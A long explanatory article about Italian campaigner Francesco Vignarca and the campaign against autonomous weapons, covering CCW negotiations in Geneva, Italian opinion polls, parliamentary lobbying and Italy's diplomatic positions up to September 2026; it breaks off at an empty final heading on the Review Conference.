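# Francesco Vignarca and the Italian campaign against autonomous weapons

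## Who Francesco Vignarca is and what the campaign demands

Francesco Vignarca is an Italian disarmament campaigner and the campaigns coordinator of Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo, the Italian Peace and Disarmament Network. Among other causes, he coordinates the Italian side of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call these weapons killer robots, while diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Unlike a political declaration, the treaty would legally bind the states that join it. It would aim to keep a human being in control of each use of force.

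Vignarca came to the subject from arms policy. He was national coordinator of the Network's forerunner, Rete Italiana per il Disarmo, from 2004 until 2020, according to *Francesco Vignarca*, a profile by C7, the civil-society forum that accompanies the G7. He has worked on military spending, procurement, arms exports and the conversion of arms factories to other uses, and he coordinates the Italian branches of campaigns on the arms trade and nuclear weapons. In 2017 he and Enrico Piovesana founded Mil€x, an observatory on Italian military expenditure. Since 2014 he has also helped lead a campaign for an unarmed civil defence service, and Pizzul interviewed him in *Un'altra difesa è possibile* (2026) about collecting signatures for a law to create one. In April 2024 two committees of the Chamber of Deputies heard him on a government bill to amend the 1990 law on arms exports, and he submitted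 his written proposals in *Documento Riassuntivo delle Considerazioni e delle Proposte* (2024).

Vignarca has a degree in astrophysics and a master's in a sociological field, and at a round table in Rome on 6 December 2023 he introduced himself as "a bit of a crossover" (translated). Archivio Disarmo, a Rome research institute that runs polls and events with the Network, published his talk there in its journal, *IRIAD Review* (2024). His premise was that new weapons matter more for politics than for engineering. Nuclear bombs reordered diplomacy after 1945, gunpowder changed how people thought about going to war, and he expects artificial intelligence to have a comparable effect.

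### The Network and the international coalition

The Network was formed on 21 September 2020, when Rete della Pace, founded in 2014, merged with Rete Italiana per il Disarmo, founded in 2004. The founding statement, Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo's *L'unione fa la forza* (2020), lists dozens of member associations, including groups of Catholic workers, Catholic scouts and students, as well as Pax Christi, the trade union confederation CGIL, two metalworkers' unions, the environmental group Legambiente and Archivio Disarmo. It also lists campaigns that the two networks already shared, including Stop Killer Robots and opposition to the F-35 fighter and to bombs for the war in Yemen.

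The Italians are one of many members of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition launched in London in April 2013. By 2024 it had more than 250 non-governmental organisations and academic partners in 70 countries, according to its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024). Rete Italiana per il Disarmo brought the campaign to Italy in November 2013, with technical help from the Italian campaign against landmines. According to Stop Killer Robots' *High-level outreach in Italy*, the public launch was in effect a visit to Rome by Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against mines. The coalition's papers, the Network's statements and Vignarca's remarks mostly agree.

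### Autonomous weapons, drones and human control

Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science at the University of Naples Federico II who spoke before Vignarca at the round table, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks its target on its own. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, because a person flies it and decides when to fire. Tamburrini admitted that the definition is broad enough to include some old and simple devices. It covers anti-personnel mines, and also Iron Dome, the Israeli system that fires on incoming rockets once an operator has switched it on. The Israeli Harpy is closer to what worries the campaign. It can circle for hours in search of a radar signal and then dive onto the source, and civilians may come near the radar in that time.

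Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition. Vignarca made this distinction in 2023, when he said of Israel's use of AI to pick targets in Gaza that "we are not yet at the level of autonomous weapons" (translated). He still thought the practice raised the same problem of responsibility, because if a bomb hits a school, it is unclear whether to blame the pilot, the colonel who gave the order, or the data that the software analysed.

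The campaign wants the law to require meaningful human control (*controllo umano significativo*), which means that a person understands, decides on and answers for each use of force. Vignarca also sees this standard as a way around the dispute over how to define an autonomous weapon, which was part of why talks had stalled. The campaign, together with the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General, chose instead to define the weapons that states may have. Vignarca told the audience, "I don't care how you do it" (translated), as long as whatever engineers invent keeps meaningful human control in place.

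This settles one dispute but may start another, since states can disagree just as long about how much control is meaningful. The International Committee of the Red Cross has made a more concrete proposal. According to Tamburrini's summary, it would ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour is hard to predict and ban the use of any autonomous weapon against people. Other autonomous weapons could operate only within limits of place, time and circumstance, under meaningful human control.

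### How the Geneva talks work

States have held these talks mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A working group, the Group of Governmental Experts, drafted elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons and finished its mandate in September 2026. Member states decide whether to open treaty negotiations, and can do so at a periodic Review Conference. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal, and supporters who want any result must weaken the text until no state objects. Vignarca called the CCW "a Vietnam" (translated) for this reason and accused the great powers of playing for time. Russia's opposition weakened the outcome of the November 2026 Review Conference, according to Farge's Reuters report, *States agree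 to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

### The case the Italian campaign made in 2013

The Italian campaign set out its case in a November 2013 dossier, Rete Italiana per il Disarmo's *Note sulla campagna "Stop Killer Robots"* (2013). The dossier names no author. Some of it may be translated, since it uses the same question-and-answer format as a paper that Human Rights Watch (2013) issued that October and the Italian campaigners had translated. Its arguments therefore belong to the organisation and cannot simply be credited to Vignarca.

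The campaigners began with international humanitarian law, which requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians exceeds the military advantage. Both rules require judgement in context. In many current wars, the fighters wear no uniform, so a soldier at close quarters has to work out what a person intends, often from that person's emotional state. The campaigners doubted that anyone could program a robot to do this, and thought it would also be hard to program one to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

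Better machine perception would weaken this argument more than any of their others. For now, some evidence supports it. Cavalli (2026) reports in *Killer robot, l'Italia favorevole a un trattato bloccato da Usa e Russia* that in November 2026 Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published tests in which 14 models repeatedly marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers in drone images as targets. Vals used no real weapons and flew no drones, so the results are little guide to how purpose-built military systems would perform. Better sensors would not answer Jody Williams's objection, quoted in the dossier, that leaving life-or-death decisions to machines crosses a moral line.

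The campaigners also worried that if a robot killed civilians unlawfully, nobody could say whether the commander, the programmer, or one of the many makers of its sensors, computers and software was liable. They argued that this matters because the prospect of punishment deters war crimes, and because punishment gives victims recognition that somebody wronged them. They also suggested that some commanders might acquire autonomous weapons rather than others to make themselves harder to hold to account.

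The campaigners also feared an arms race. Once some countries field these weapons, others may feel obliged to abandon restraint. The campaigners wanted an agreement before investment, technical momentum and new military doctrine made it difficult to change course. A government that expects to lose fewer soldiers may also go to war more readily.

Vignarca took up this last point in 2023, using drones as his evidence. He described a man in Las Vegas who says goodbye to his wife and children in the morning, goes to work and carries out an attack over Pakistan with a joystick. A politician finds such a raid easier to order than the deployment of an air force unit, which costs far more and attracts public notice. Autonomous systems, he argued, could make attacks even easier to order. The argument is plausible, but the dossier's own figures suggest that cheap weapons don't by themselves determine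 how often a government uses force. American drone attacks fell from 117 in 2010 to a little over 20 in 2013, though the technology remained just as available.

The campaigners conceded that autonomous weapons might have real advantages. Armies would need fewer soldiers on the battlefield and would lose fewer. A machine might detect and hit targets faster and more precisely than a system under human direction, and it would not feel hunger, exhaustion, fear or anger. But the campaigners argued that it would also lack compassion, which can hold soldiers back from killing civilians even when commanders order it. Sparing soldiers might also shift more of the danger to civilians. They added that semi-autonomous weapons could deliver many of the same benefits, with software processing the data quickly and a person still making the decision. This works well enough against fear and fatigue but less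 well on speed, because a person needs time to approve each shot and an enemy whose weapons need no approval would not have that delay.

The campaigners concluded from this that states should ban the weapons outright. They argued that regulation would allow fully autonomous weapons to exist, and that these would end up with repressive governments and armed groups that ignore the rules. Autocrats would want them because even loyal troops may refuse to fire on their own people. A ban would also be clearer and easier to enforce. An obvious objection is that anyone who ignores regulations will ignore a ban too. The campaigners answered that autocrats can't acquire weapons that nobody builds. Ten years later, Vignarca answered that nobody would take murder out of the penal code because murders still happen, and that norms change behaviour over time.

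The campaigners wanted a ban before armies had the weapons, because afterwards, they warned, it would be very hard to put "the genie back in the bottle" (translated). They suggested national moratoria as a first step. Their precedent was the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed in 1995 before anyone had used them. Vignarca cites the same case and says it is the only precedent. The laser ban is a protocol to the CCW, so it shows that the CCW can produce a preventive ban. But governments would be giving up much more with autonomous weapons, because a blinding laser is a single device with a single purpose, while engineers can build autonomy into aircraft, ships, missiles and guns.

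### What Ukraine does to the argument for acting first

In 2013 the campaigners wrote that the technology "does not yet exist" (translated). They pointed to precursors such as the X-47B, an American aircraft designed to take off, land and refuel by itself, and to a 2012 Pentagon decision to keep humans in lethal decisions for at least ten years. The coalition Stop Killer Robots stated in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) that autonomous weapons had reached the battlefield, citing Ukraine as an example. It repeated the claim in Corriere del Ticino's *«Bisogna fermare i "robot killer" prima che sia troppo tardi»* (November 2026).

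There is less public evidence than those statements suggest that a weapon has found and killed people without human supervision. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian defence entrepreneur, gave *New Scientist* one detailed account, which Piccioli (2026) retold in *In Ucraina l'IA ha ucciso in autonomia. Ecco come*. In his account, ten small drones flew several kilometres towards an area between Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which the software identified and attacked targets. The operators had no video link and could not intervene. Piloted drones that went in afterwards reportedly found dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck.

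There is no direct proof of the test, and the story relies on one man in the industry. The article dates the test to "a few months ago" (translated) in one place and to about two years ago in another. Kokhanovskyy also said it was a one-off trial and that nobody has used the mode since. Piccioli adds that Ukraine's rules let AI find and track targets but leave the final authorisation to a person.

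Italian campaigners have used more cautious words than the coalition. Archivio Disarmo's *Killer robots, oggi al Senato l'incontro per fermare le armi autonome letali* (2026) quotes the physicist and Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi, who in January 2026 called the drones of the Ukraine war semi-autonomous. Vignarca said on the same occasion that "we are ever closer to total autonomy" (translated), which implies that armies had not reached it. The difference depends partly on how autonomous weapons are defined. The Harpy already counts as one under Tamburrini's two functions, but if the term covers only machines that hunt people unsupervised, the trial near Bakhmut may be the only recorded case.

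Even so, the case for a preventive ban is weaker than it was in 2013. Campaigners can no longer say with confidence that nobody has used such weapons, and that doubt removes much of the force of the blinding-laser precedent. The closer comparison is now the anti-personnel mine, which states banned only after decades of use. Vignarca had cited mines as the pattern this campaign was meant to break. The warning about timing holds up better. The dossier predicted that governments would become reluctant to give up a weapon once they had invested in it. If so, early use in Ukraine is a reason to hurry, and the coalition now presents it as one. But it also helps opponents of a treaty, who can answer that their armies would be giving up something their enemies may already have.

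### From a total ban to prohibitions and rules

The demand has changed too. At its launch, Stop Killer Robots (2013) called for "a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, and the Italian dossier adopted the same goal. By March 2019 the coalition was asking states, through Wareham's (2019) *Statement on Options for Future Work*, to prohibit systems that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. That November it circulated a proposal for a treaty combining prohibitions with positive obligations, which it later explained in Stop Killer Robots (2020). In *Our policies*, Stop Killer Robots now calls on states to ban autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, ban all systems that use sensors to target people, and regulate other autonomous weapons so that humans control them in practice.

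Vignarca's language has changed in the same way. In 2019 he was one of four promoters of a scientists' appeal, Amoroso, Latella and colleagues' *Appello dei ricercatori di intelligenza artificiale, robotica e informatica*, which supported a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons. In a 2023 talk he still spoke of a treaty that could ban them, but he also described the weapon that states may keep. In January 2026 he called for "norms that ensure meaningful human control" (translated).

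The two-part treaty is in one respect less strict than the 2013 definition. Iron Dome selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so a literal reading of that definition would have outlawed it, but the treaty could allow it within limits. The old objection to regulation, that permitted weapons may spread, also still applies to any weapons the treaty would regulate rather than ban. However, the coalition now explicitly calls for a ban on weapons aimed at people, regardless of how much control their operators claim to have.

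This goes beyond what governments have drafted, as the August 2026 paper shows. Stop Killer Robots wanted the Review Conference to open negotiations on a CCW protocol, starting from the experts' text and finishing within a year. It counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and more than 70 ready to negotiate from that text. The coalition found that the text contained elements for rules on human control but no ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and it insisted that negotiators address such a ban. Vignarca does not raise that ban in the 2023 talk or the January 2026 statement.

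The coalition also saw a way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority of members (at least 65) agree, a conference open to all countries must be held to negotiate it. By the coalition's count, 66 members had already said they were ready to negotiate from the text. However, declaring readiness is a smaller step than voting to bypass Russia or the United States, and the majority that convenes a conference cannot oblige any country to join the resulting treaty.

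In 2023, Vignarca had looked to the majority in the UN General Assembly. If the CCW talks in Geneva stayed blocked, he said, states could write their treaty outside the CCW, as they had done for landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. He expected this to end the blocking states' control over the process. In November 2026, those states were still able to keep a negotiating mandate out of the CCW's decision.

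## Pressing parliament and winning public support in Italy

Italian deputies voted on autonomous weapons in December 2017, seven months before the campaigners held a seminar for them, but accounts of the vote differ. *Killer robots* (2018), the seminar's concept note by Rete Italiana per il Disarmo, reports that the Chamber of Deputies rejected a ban proposed by Stefano Quintarelli in favour of other texts, which the organisers called "rather generic" (translated) but broadly in line with what they wanted. *Uso e sviluppo delle armi autonome* (Ronzitti, 2018), a briefing for parliament, reports that on 6 December the Chamber approved a motion by Carrozza and other deputies, which sought an international moratorium on developing autonomous weapons and a ban on developing and selling them in Italy.

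Both accounts could be true if the Chamber rejected Quintarelli's motion and passed Carrozza's in a weaker form. That may be what happened, since Ronzitti gives the purpose of the motion but not its final wording. Neither account includes a vote count, and Vignarca does not seem to have commented on the result. A motion only expresses the Chamber's wishes to the government and doesn't change the law. If the Chamber did call for a moratorium, this had little visible effect. In July 2018 the organisers still described Italy as opposed to an international ban or regulation, and quoted its view that general limits would be "premature" (translated).

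### The 2018 seminar and the scientists' appeal

Rete Italiana per il Disarmo and USPID, an Italian union of scientists for disarmament, planned the seminar with Archivio Disarmo for 5 July 2018, in a parliamentary building in Rome. The first half was for experts, including Tamburrini, the economist Raul Caruso and Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX. The second half was for a debate about the position Italy would take abroad. The organisers put Vignarca on a panel with two members of the Chamber's defence committee, Luca Frusone of the Five Star Movement and Erasmo Palazzotto of the left-wing Liberi e Uguali. They also invited Lia Quartapelle, a Democratic Party deputy on the foreign affairs committee. The programme was drawn up in advance, so it shows whom the organisers hoped to reach but not what the deputies said or promised.

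The organisers wanted parliament to take up the subject again, look into legislation and push Italy to play a larger part in the international debate. They thought time was short. *Dal dibattito in sede ONU forte convergenza* (2018), a press release from Rete Italiana per il Disarmo that April, included the international coalition's call for a treaty by the end of 2019.

Ronzitti had also urged parliament to press the government, but he warned against negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, because the technologically advanced states might then refuse to ratify it. Five years later, Vignarca recommended that route if the Geneva talks stayed blocked.

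In early 2019 the campaigners again asked the government and parliament to take a position, which suggests that the seminar had not produced one. This time they asked through scientists, in Rete Italiana per il Disarmo's *Appello dei ricercatori di intelligenza artificiale, robotica e informatica e discipline collegate*. Vignarca promoted the appeal with Tamburrini, Daniele Amoroso of the University of Cagliari's law department, and Diego Latella of a computer science institute at Italy's National Research Council.

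The promoters raised four objections to autonomous weapons. Three had appeared in the 2013 dossier: that the weapons threaten humanitarian law, that they make it hard to trace responsibility for war crimes, and that they let machines decide whether a person lives or dies. The fourth was that potential victims can no longer appeal to the humanity they share with an adversary.

The point about shared humanity also applies to artillery, because the victim of a shell can't appeal to anyone either. To distinguish autonomous weapons from artillery, the promoters would need to add that a person chose to fire the shell, and the argument would then be mostly about who decides.

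They also warned that autonomous weapons could speed up conflicts and react to one another in ways people could not follow or control. Tamburrini later compared this to the Wall Street "flash crash", when automated trading systems interacted unexpectedly and sent prices plunging.

The promoters asked the government and parliament to take a firm stand against autonomous weapons, starting with the CCW meeting in Geneva on 25–29 March 2019. They wrote that Italy should join the states and national parliaments that already supported a binding treaty to ban these weapons.

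Because the request came from researchers and the appeal opens by praising Italy's plans to invest in AI, its supporters could not easily be dismissed as enemies of the technology. Tamburrini has also argued that physicists, chemists and biologists each took responsibility for the weapons their sciences made possible, and that it is now computer scientists' turn. However, only one of the four promoters worked in computer science, so the appeal's authority depended on its signatories. The published text gives an address for joining but doesn't say how many people signed, and there seems to be no public record of an official answer.

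### Speaking to students

On 6 December 2023, Archivio Disarmo held a round table at Sapienza University in Rome with the university's physics and social science departments, and students from both fields filled the theatre. The occasion was a book on drones and autonomous weapons, edited by the sociologist Francesca Farruggia, with a preface by Giorgio Parisi. Farruggia told the students that governments and parliaments make the agreements, but civil society has to push for them.

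Vignarca said that the impact of technology on war "is not only technological, it is above all political" (translated), according to the transcript in IRIAD Review's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2024). Archivio Disarmo's press release, *Le guerre in mano alle macchine, il Premio Nobel Parisi* (2023), shortened this to "more political than technological" (translated). From this premise, he went on to argue that people who work for peace should help write new rules whenever science and technology create new dangers.

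He also explained how the campaign against anti-personnel mines had changed public opinion. In the 1970s and 1980s, he said, armies and manufacturers promoted the mine as the perfect soldier, one that never ate, drank or slept and was always on guard. Campaigners began by shifting attention from this supposed efficiency to what mines did to people. This is harder to do with autonomous weapons. Mine campaigners could point to decades of casualties, but few victims of autonomous weapons are known, so today's campaigners have to ask people to imagine the harm.

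Parisi focused on accountability. He said that whenever someone is killed, a person with a heart as well as a brain should have decided whether it was necessary. He compared AI to the printing press, which societies eventually regulated with dozens of laws, such as those that make an editor answerable for what a newspaper prints. He added that treaties require political will, but that experts from each country must also agree on what can be controlled.

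Vignarca cited as good news that Italy had voted with a large majority in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly a few weeks earlier. A footnote in the journal links his remark to a UN advisory body on AI, but he almost certainly meant the committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which the Network had welcomed in a statement published by Atlas of Wars.

Near the end, Vignarca made a concrete proposal to add autonomous weapons to the requests of the G7's civil-society forum. He was replying to Parisi, who had described how the science academies of the G7 countries send their governments a joint statement before each summit. In 2019 Parisi, as president of Italy's Accademia dei Lincei, had signed one warning that autonomous weapons could start an arms race and make war more likely. Vignarca said the civil-society forum had a working group on nuclear disarmament, which Japan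 had pressed for, and that under Italy's presidency in 2024 the group would also deal with peace and common security.

*IRIAD Review* described Vignarca's proposal as one for international control of AI in war, which is broader than what he said. Such control would also cover software that recommends targets to a human commander, like the Israeli systems he had just criticised. His proposal was modest, since the forum can make requests of the G7 governments but cannot make decisions for them.

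Archivio Disarmo has continued this outreach. In July 2026 its president, the sociologist Fabrizio Battistelli, described to Il Sole 24 Ore (2026) a captain who has ten seconds to approve or refuse an attack. When the interviewer asked how people could support the campaign, he said they should take part in its events.

### What the opinion polls show

The campaigners say most Italians agree with them, and cite two polls as support. Archivio Disarmo designed the polls, and a company called Demetra collected the answers.

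Archivio Disarmo's *L'opinione pubblica italiana e le armi autonome* (2019) reports a survey of 1,000 adults, which Demetra conducted on 8–12 February 2019, half by telephone and half online. The question began with the statement that some countries were known to be developing autonomous weapons "able to operate alone on the battlefield" (translated). Respondents chose between very opposed, fairly opposed, fairly in favour and very in favour. In total, 69 per cent were opposed. Archivio Disarmo published the results on 14 March, eleven days before the Geneva meeting named in the scientists' appeal.

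*Intelligenza artificiale vs intelligenza popolare* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) reported the second poll, a February 2025 online survey of 802 people. This time 74 per cent opposed the military use of autonomous weapons and 15 per cent were in favour. Men and women answered almost identically, although women are normally more reluctant to support the use of force. Opposition was lowest among people aged 25 to 34, at 65 per cent, and highest among those over 65, at 84 per cent.

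Archivio Disarmo belongs to the international coalition and ran the 2019 poll as part of the campaign's activities, so it is not a neutral pollster. The 2025 poll had a more official setting, as part of a research project for the Italian foreign ministry. The ministry also helped fund *Lo stato dell'Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione* (Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2025). Outside fieldwork protects against bias in counting the answers, but Archivio Disarmo still chose the questions.

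The 2019 question is fairly restrained, with no mention of "killer robots" or dead civilians. But it stresses that the weapons act alone and leaves out any possible advantage, such as fewer soldiers killed. The published answers also include no "don't know", although most people had probably thought little about the subject. Even in 2025, half of the respondents said they knew little about autonomous weapons and another 35 per cent said they knew nothing. However, the reminder that some countries were already developing the weapons could have made a few people more willing to accept them.

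Battistelli and Farruggia do not give the exact wording of the main 2025 question, but their other results show how much wording can matter. Asked whether any circumstances justified using autonomous weapons, 18 per cent of respondents chose attacks on purely military targets, 12 per cent a last resort in extreme situations, and 9 per cent reducing losses in their own army. That total of 39 per cent is far more than the 15 per cent who said they were in favour, but 60 per cent answered that nothing could justify using the weapons. A majority therefore rejected them even when shown some of the best arguments for them, which is better evidence for the campaign than the headline figure.

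The survey's questions about danger are less useful because they listed possible risks without matching benefits, and most people rated nearly all the risks as likely. Use by terrorists or criminals came first, at 77 per cent, followed by technical errors at 75 per cent and difficulty in assigning responsibility at 72 per cent. The exception was use by authoritarian governments, which 47 per cent thought unlikely. The campaigners had emphasised that danger in 2013, but they seem not to have convinced the public.

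When asked about human control over attack decisions, 65 per cent of respondents said it should always be guaranteed, 21 per cent said autonomous weapons should not exist, and 8 per cent would let them act entirely on their own. Public opinion is thus closer to the campaign's current demand for meaningful human control than to the total ban it first sought.

The change in opinion between the two polls is hard to measure. Battistelli and Farruggia report that opposition rose five points, slightly more than chance would normally produce with random samples of this size. But Demetra dropped the telephone interviews, and in 2025 about a tenth of respondents took neither side, an answer missing from the 2019 results. Of those who took a side in 2025, 83 per cent were opposed. Some of the increase may also have little to do with weapons. In another survey that Battistelli and Farruggia cite, the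 share of Italians who saw AI in general as a threat rose from 35.8 per cent in 2023 to 51 per cent in 2024.

Battistelli has defended the public's right to a say despite its lack of technical knowledge. He compares ordinary citizens to someone who looks at a landscape from a distance and misses the details but sees the whole. That is a fair reason to listen to them, but it doesn't show that politicians will lose votes by ignoring them, and people who know little about a subject are unlikely to base their vote on it. Most respondents also looked beyond Rome for a solution, with 64 per cent choosing the European Union, multilateral treaties or the United Nations as the most effective way to regulate the weapons.

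### Back to parliament

Governments still have to negotiate an international treaty, which gives the campaigners a reason to keep lobbying in Rome. Autonomous weapons have come before parliament in other ways since the 2018 seminar. In January 2023 the Chamber received *I sistemi d'arma autonomi letali (LAWS) e il loro necessario inquadramento* (2023), a resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe on how European human rights law should deal with these weapons. Vignarca's own 2024 hearing in the Chamber was about arms exports.

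On 15 January 2026 the Network and Archivio Disarmo held a public meeting in the Senate, hosted by Senator Tino Magni of the opposition Greens and Left Alliance. According to Archivio Disarmo, the organisers wanted to revive the political debate, involve members of every parliamentary group and persuade Italy to take an active part in future negotiations.

The speakers came from well beyond the peace movement. Besides Parisi, they included Riccardo Noury of Amnesty International Italy, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia and Marco Carlizzi, who chairs the ethical investment company Etica Sgr. Tommaso Natoli of the Italian Red Cross argued that nobody can guarantee that civilians will be protected if autonomous systems choose the targets. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the international coalition, asked states for clear commitments, a timetable and formal negotiations.

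Battistelli answered the main legal argument against a treaty, that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons. He attributed that view to the United States and Russia, but the organisers of the 2018 seminar had attributed it to Italy as well. He said the existing principles are necessary but too general to be enough without specific rules. He wanted a treaty that would regulate research and development now, and later ban the use of systems without meaningful human control. This order is surprising because the campaign began by trying to stop the weapons before anyone had built them.

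Vignarca warned that the newest AI weapons were bringing "a complete dehumanisation of war" (translated). He had explained at Sapienza that software which selects targets makes dehumanisation a technical matter as well as a cultural and political one, because no human being able to reason or feel empathy is then looking at the target. He also appealed to people who work for peace to help create new rules, in nearly the same words that Archivio Disarmo had quoted from him in 2023.

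The meeting aimed to reach all parties, but it is unclear how far it succeeded. Archivio Disarmo named no member of parliament except Magni and reported no commitments, though the Senate returned to the subject that autumn through proposed amendments. A month after the meeting, 14 members of the European Parliament, six of them Italian, sent the EU's foreign policy chief a written question, *Sistemi di armi letali autonomi controllati dall'IA* (Tamburrano, Della Valle and colleagues, 2026). Nothing connects the question to the Network, but it gives some idea of where Italian support lies. The six Italians sat with the Left, the Greens and the Socialists, and none belonged to Italy's governing parties.

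## Italy's position in Geneva and its laws at home

While campaigners lobbied in Rome, Italy's diplomats in Geneva were cautious at first but gradually came to support a treaty. In November 2013, the month the campaign reached Italy, Ambassador Vinicio Mati spoke of the importance of monitoring military research on "robot killers", according to the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Disarmament, Amb. Mati* (2013). He also spoke of banning anti-personnel mines, but he did not propose a ban on robots. The foreign minister, Emma Bonino, had just met Jody Williams. The ministry reported that they agreed to follow the debate closely and to encourage critical discussion, especially in the European Union. Its account of the meeting does not mention a ban, which Williams wanted.

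In April 2018 Rete Italiana per il Disarmo reported that 26 countries supported a ban and that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had refused to start negotiations. It did not name Italy in either group. By July it described Italy as opposed to new international limits, so Italy was probably among the states that continued the talks without wanting them to produce a law. In October 2022 Italy still endorsed the experts' mandate, which continued the discussion without committing any state to a result.

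Italy went further in autumn 2023, when it co-sponsored the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. This was apparently the vote that Vignarca welcomed at Sapienza. Austria introduced the resolution, which expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. In a statement published by Atlas of Wars, the Network called the vote "a major step forward" and named Italy among the sponsors, but noted that the text did not call for negotiations.

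By early 2024, Italy supported a "two-tier approach" to autonomous weapons, which would ban systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and regulate others. The clearest evidence is *Ambassador Leonardo Bencini's statement at the Meeting*, an undated page from the Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament. The page seems to come from the first session after states renewed the expert group's mandate in 2023, and Italy may have adopted the position somewhat earlier.

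According to the mission's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bencini said at a later session, probably in August 2024, that the result "should eventually be an Additional Protocol" to the CCW. A protocol binds the states that join it, so Italy had accepted the principle of binding law about two years before the Review Conference. The protocol was still "at the core of Italy's position" in September 2025, according to the mission's *Italy's Participation in the Second 2025 Session* (2025).

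Two months later, however, Italy was not among the 31 sponsors of the General Assembly's third resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The committee adopted the resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, but the coalition did not report how each country voted. Italy's absence from the sponsors may mean little, because the resolution supported the work of the CCW, Italy's preferred forum, and Italy had no obvious reason to object.

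### What Italy would ban

In their report for the foreign ministry, Battistelli and colleagues divide states into "liberalisers", who oppose binding bans; "prohibitionists", who want a total ban; and "dualists", who would ban some weapons and regulate others (terms translated). By that classification, Italy's stated position and the current position of Stop Killer Robots are both dualist. But the coalition would ban weapons without meaningful human control and weapons aimed at people, while Italy would ban systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which are mostly illegal already.

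In March 2026, Italian diplomats told the experts in Geneva that existing law "fully applies to new weaponry", according to the mission's *Section II* (2026). The United States and Russia use the same premise to argue that a treaty is unnecessary, but Italy wanted the future instrument to address how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons.

A ban could be useful even if it mostly repeated existing law. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of their own new weapons under its Article 36. In a treaty, they could agree in advance that certain kinds of weapon are unlawful, rather than leaving each government to judge its own. Italy sought little more than the existing reviews. In the mission's *Section IV* (2026), it accepted a draft that no longer mentioned human judgment and control in the passage on reviews, because Article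 36 applied and another section covered human control.

Italy also defines the weapons more narrowly than the campaign does. In the mission's *Section I* (2026), Italy required a weapon to identify targets on its own as well as select and attack them, with autonomy in "all the three critical phases". On a strict reading, this could exclude a weapon if a person identified the possible targets and the software chose among them and fired. But Italy accepted that a weapon can count as autonomous even if an operator enters its initial parameters, which narrows this loophole. It wanted to leave the exclusion of particular systems to later negotiations.

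Italy and the campaign are closer on human control. Italy described the draft's requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as "of utmost importance" in its mission's *Section III* (2026). It supported an obligation to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, and another to have a person intervene if a mission's parameters change significantly. It said the second obligation would limit the use of systems that continue learning after activation and can rewrite the mission set by humans.

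The requirement is flexible. A navy could reasonably need less control over a system that shoots down missiles in the open sea than over one that operates in a city. But a commander could also use the word "context" to argue that very little control was appropriate. Italian diplomats have used several terms, including "sufficient human control" in 2024. The mission's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2026), a web page about a meeting that September, uses the campaign's phrase, "meaningful human control", but the speech Italy gave there does not.

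The disagreement over research may prove more serious. Italy complained in March that the draft's wording on manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and training was unclear and could to some extent constrain technological research. The Italian campaigners have wanted limits on development since 2013. If the treaty covered only the use of these weapons, armies could keep buying and improving them.

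### The experts' text of September 2026

As the talks entered their final months, the expert group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said progress was urgent (Le Poidevin, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, 2026). The last session opened on 31 August. Italy called for a framework "based on prohibitions and regulations" (Italian mission, *Italy's Participation in the Opening of the Second 2026 Session*, 2026). The experts reached consensus on the night of Friday, 4 September.

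In its summary of the agreed definition, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Onu* mentions selecting and attacking targets but not identifying them. This is closer to the campaign's wording than to Italy's, although the short news report may have simplified the definition. Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, called the text an important step towards regulation. In their mission's *The 128 States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2026), Italian diplomats called it "a positive signal" in a time of deep divisions.

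Activists were more critical, according to TGCOM24's *Armi letali autonome, van Rooijen (Stop Killer Robots)* (2026). Nicole van Rooijen, director of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, told the broadcaster that the United States, Israel and Russia did not want a binding treaty. They could probably accept the experts' text because it only listed elements for a possible instrument, and agreeing to it did not oblige anyone to turn them into law.

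Italy had a chance to ask for a treaty three days later, when states met to prepare the Review Conference. In its speech, *Preparatory Committee of the Seventh Review Conference* (2026), Italy congratulated in den Bosch and looked forward to "agreeing on further steps", but did not mention negotiations, a protocol on autonomous weapons or a deadline. It gave more of the speech to improvised explosive devices, the use of explosive weapons in towns, and mines.

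### What the Review Conference decided

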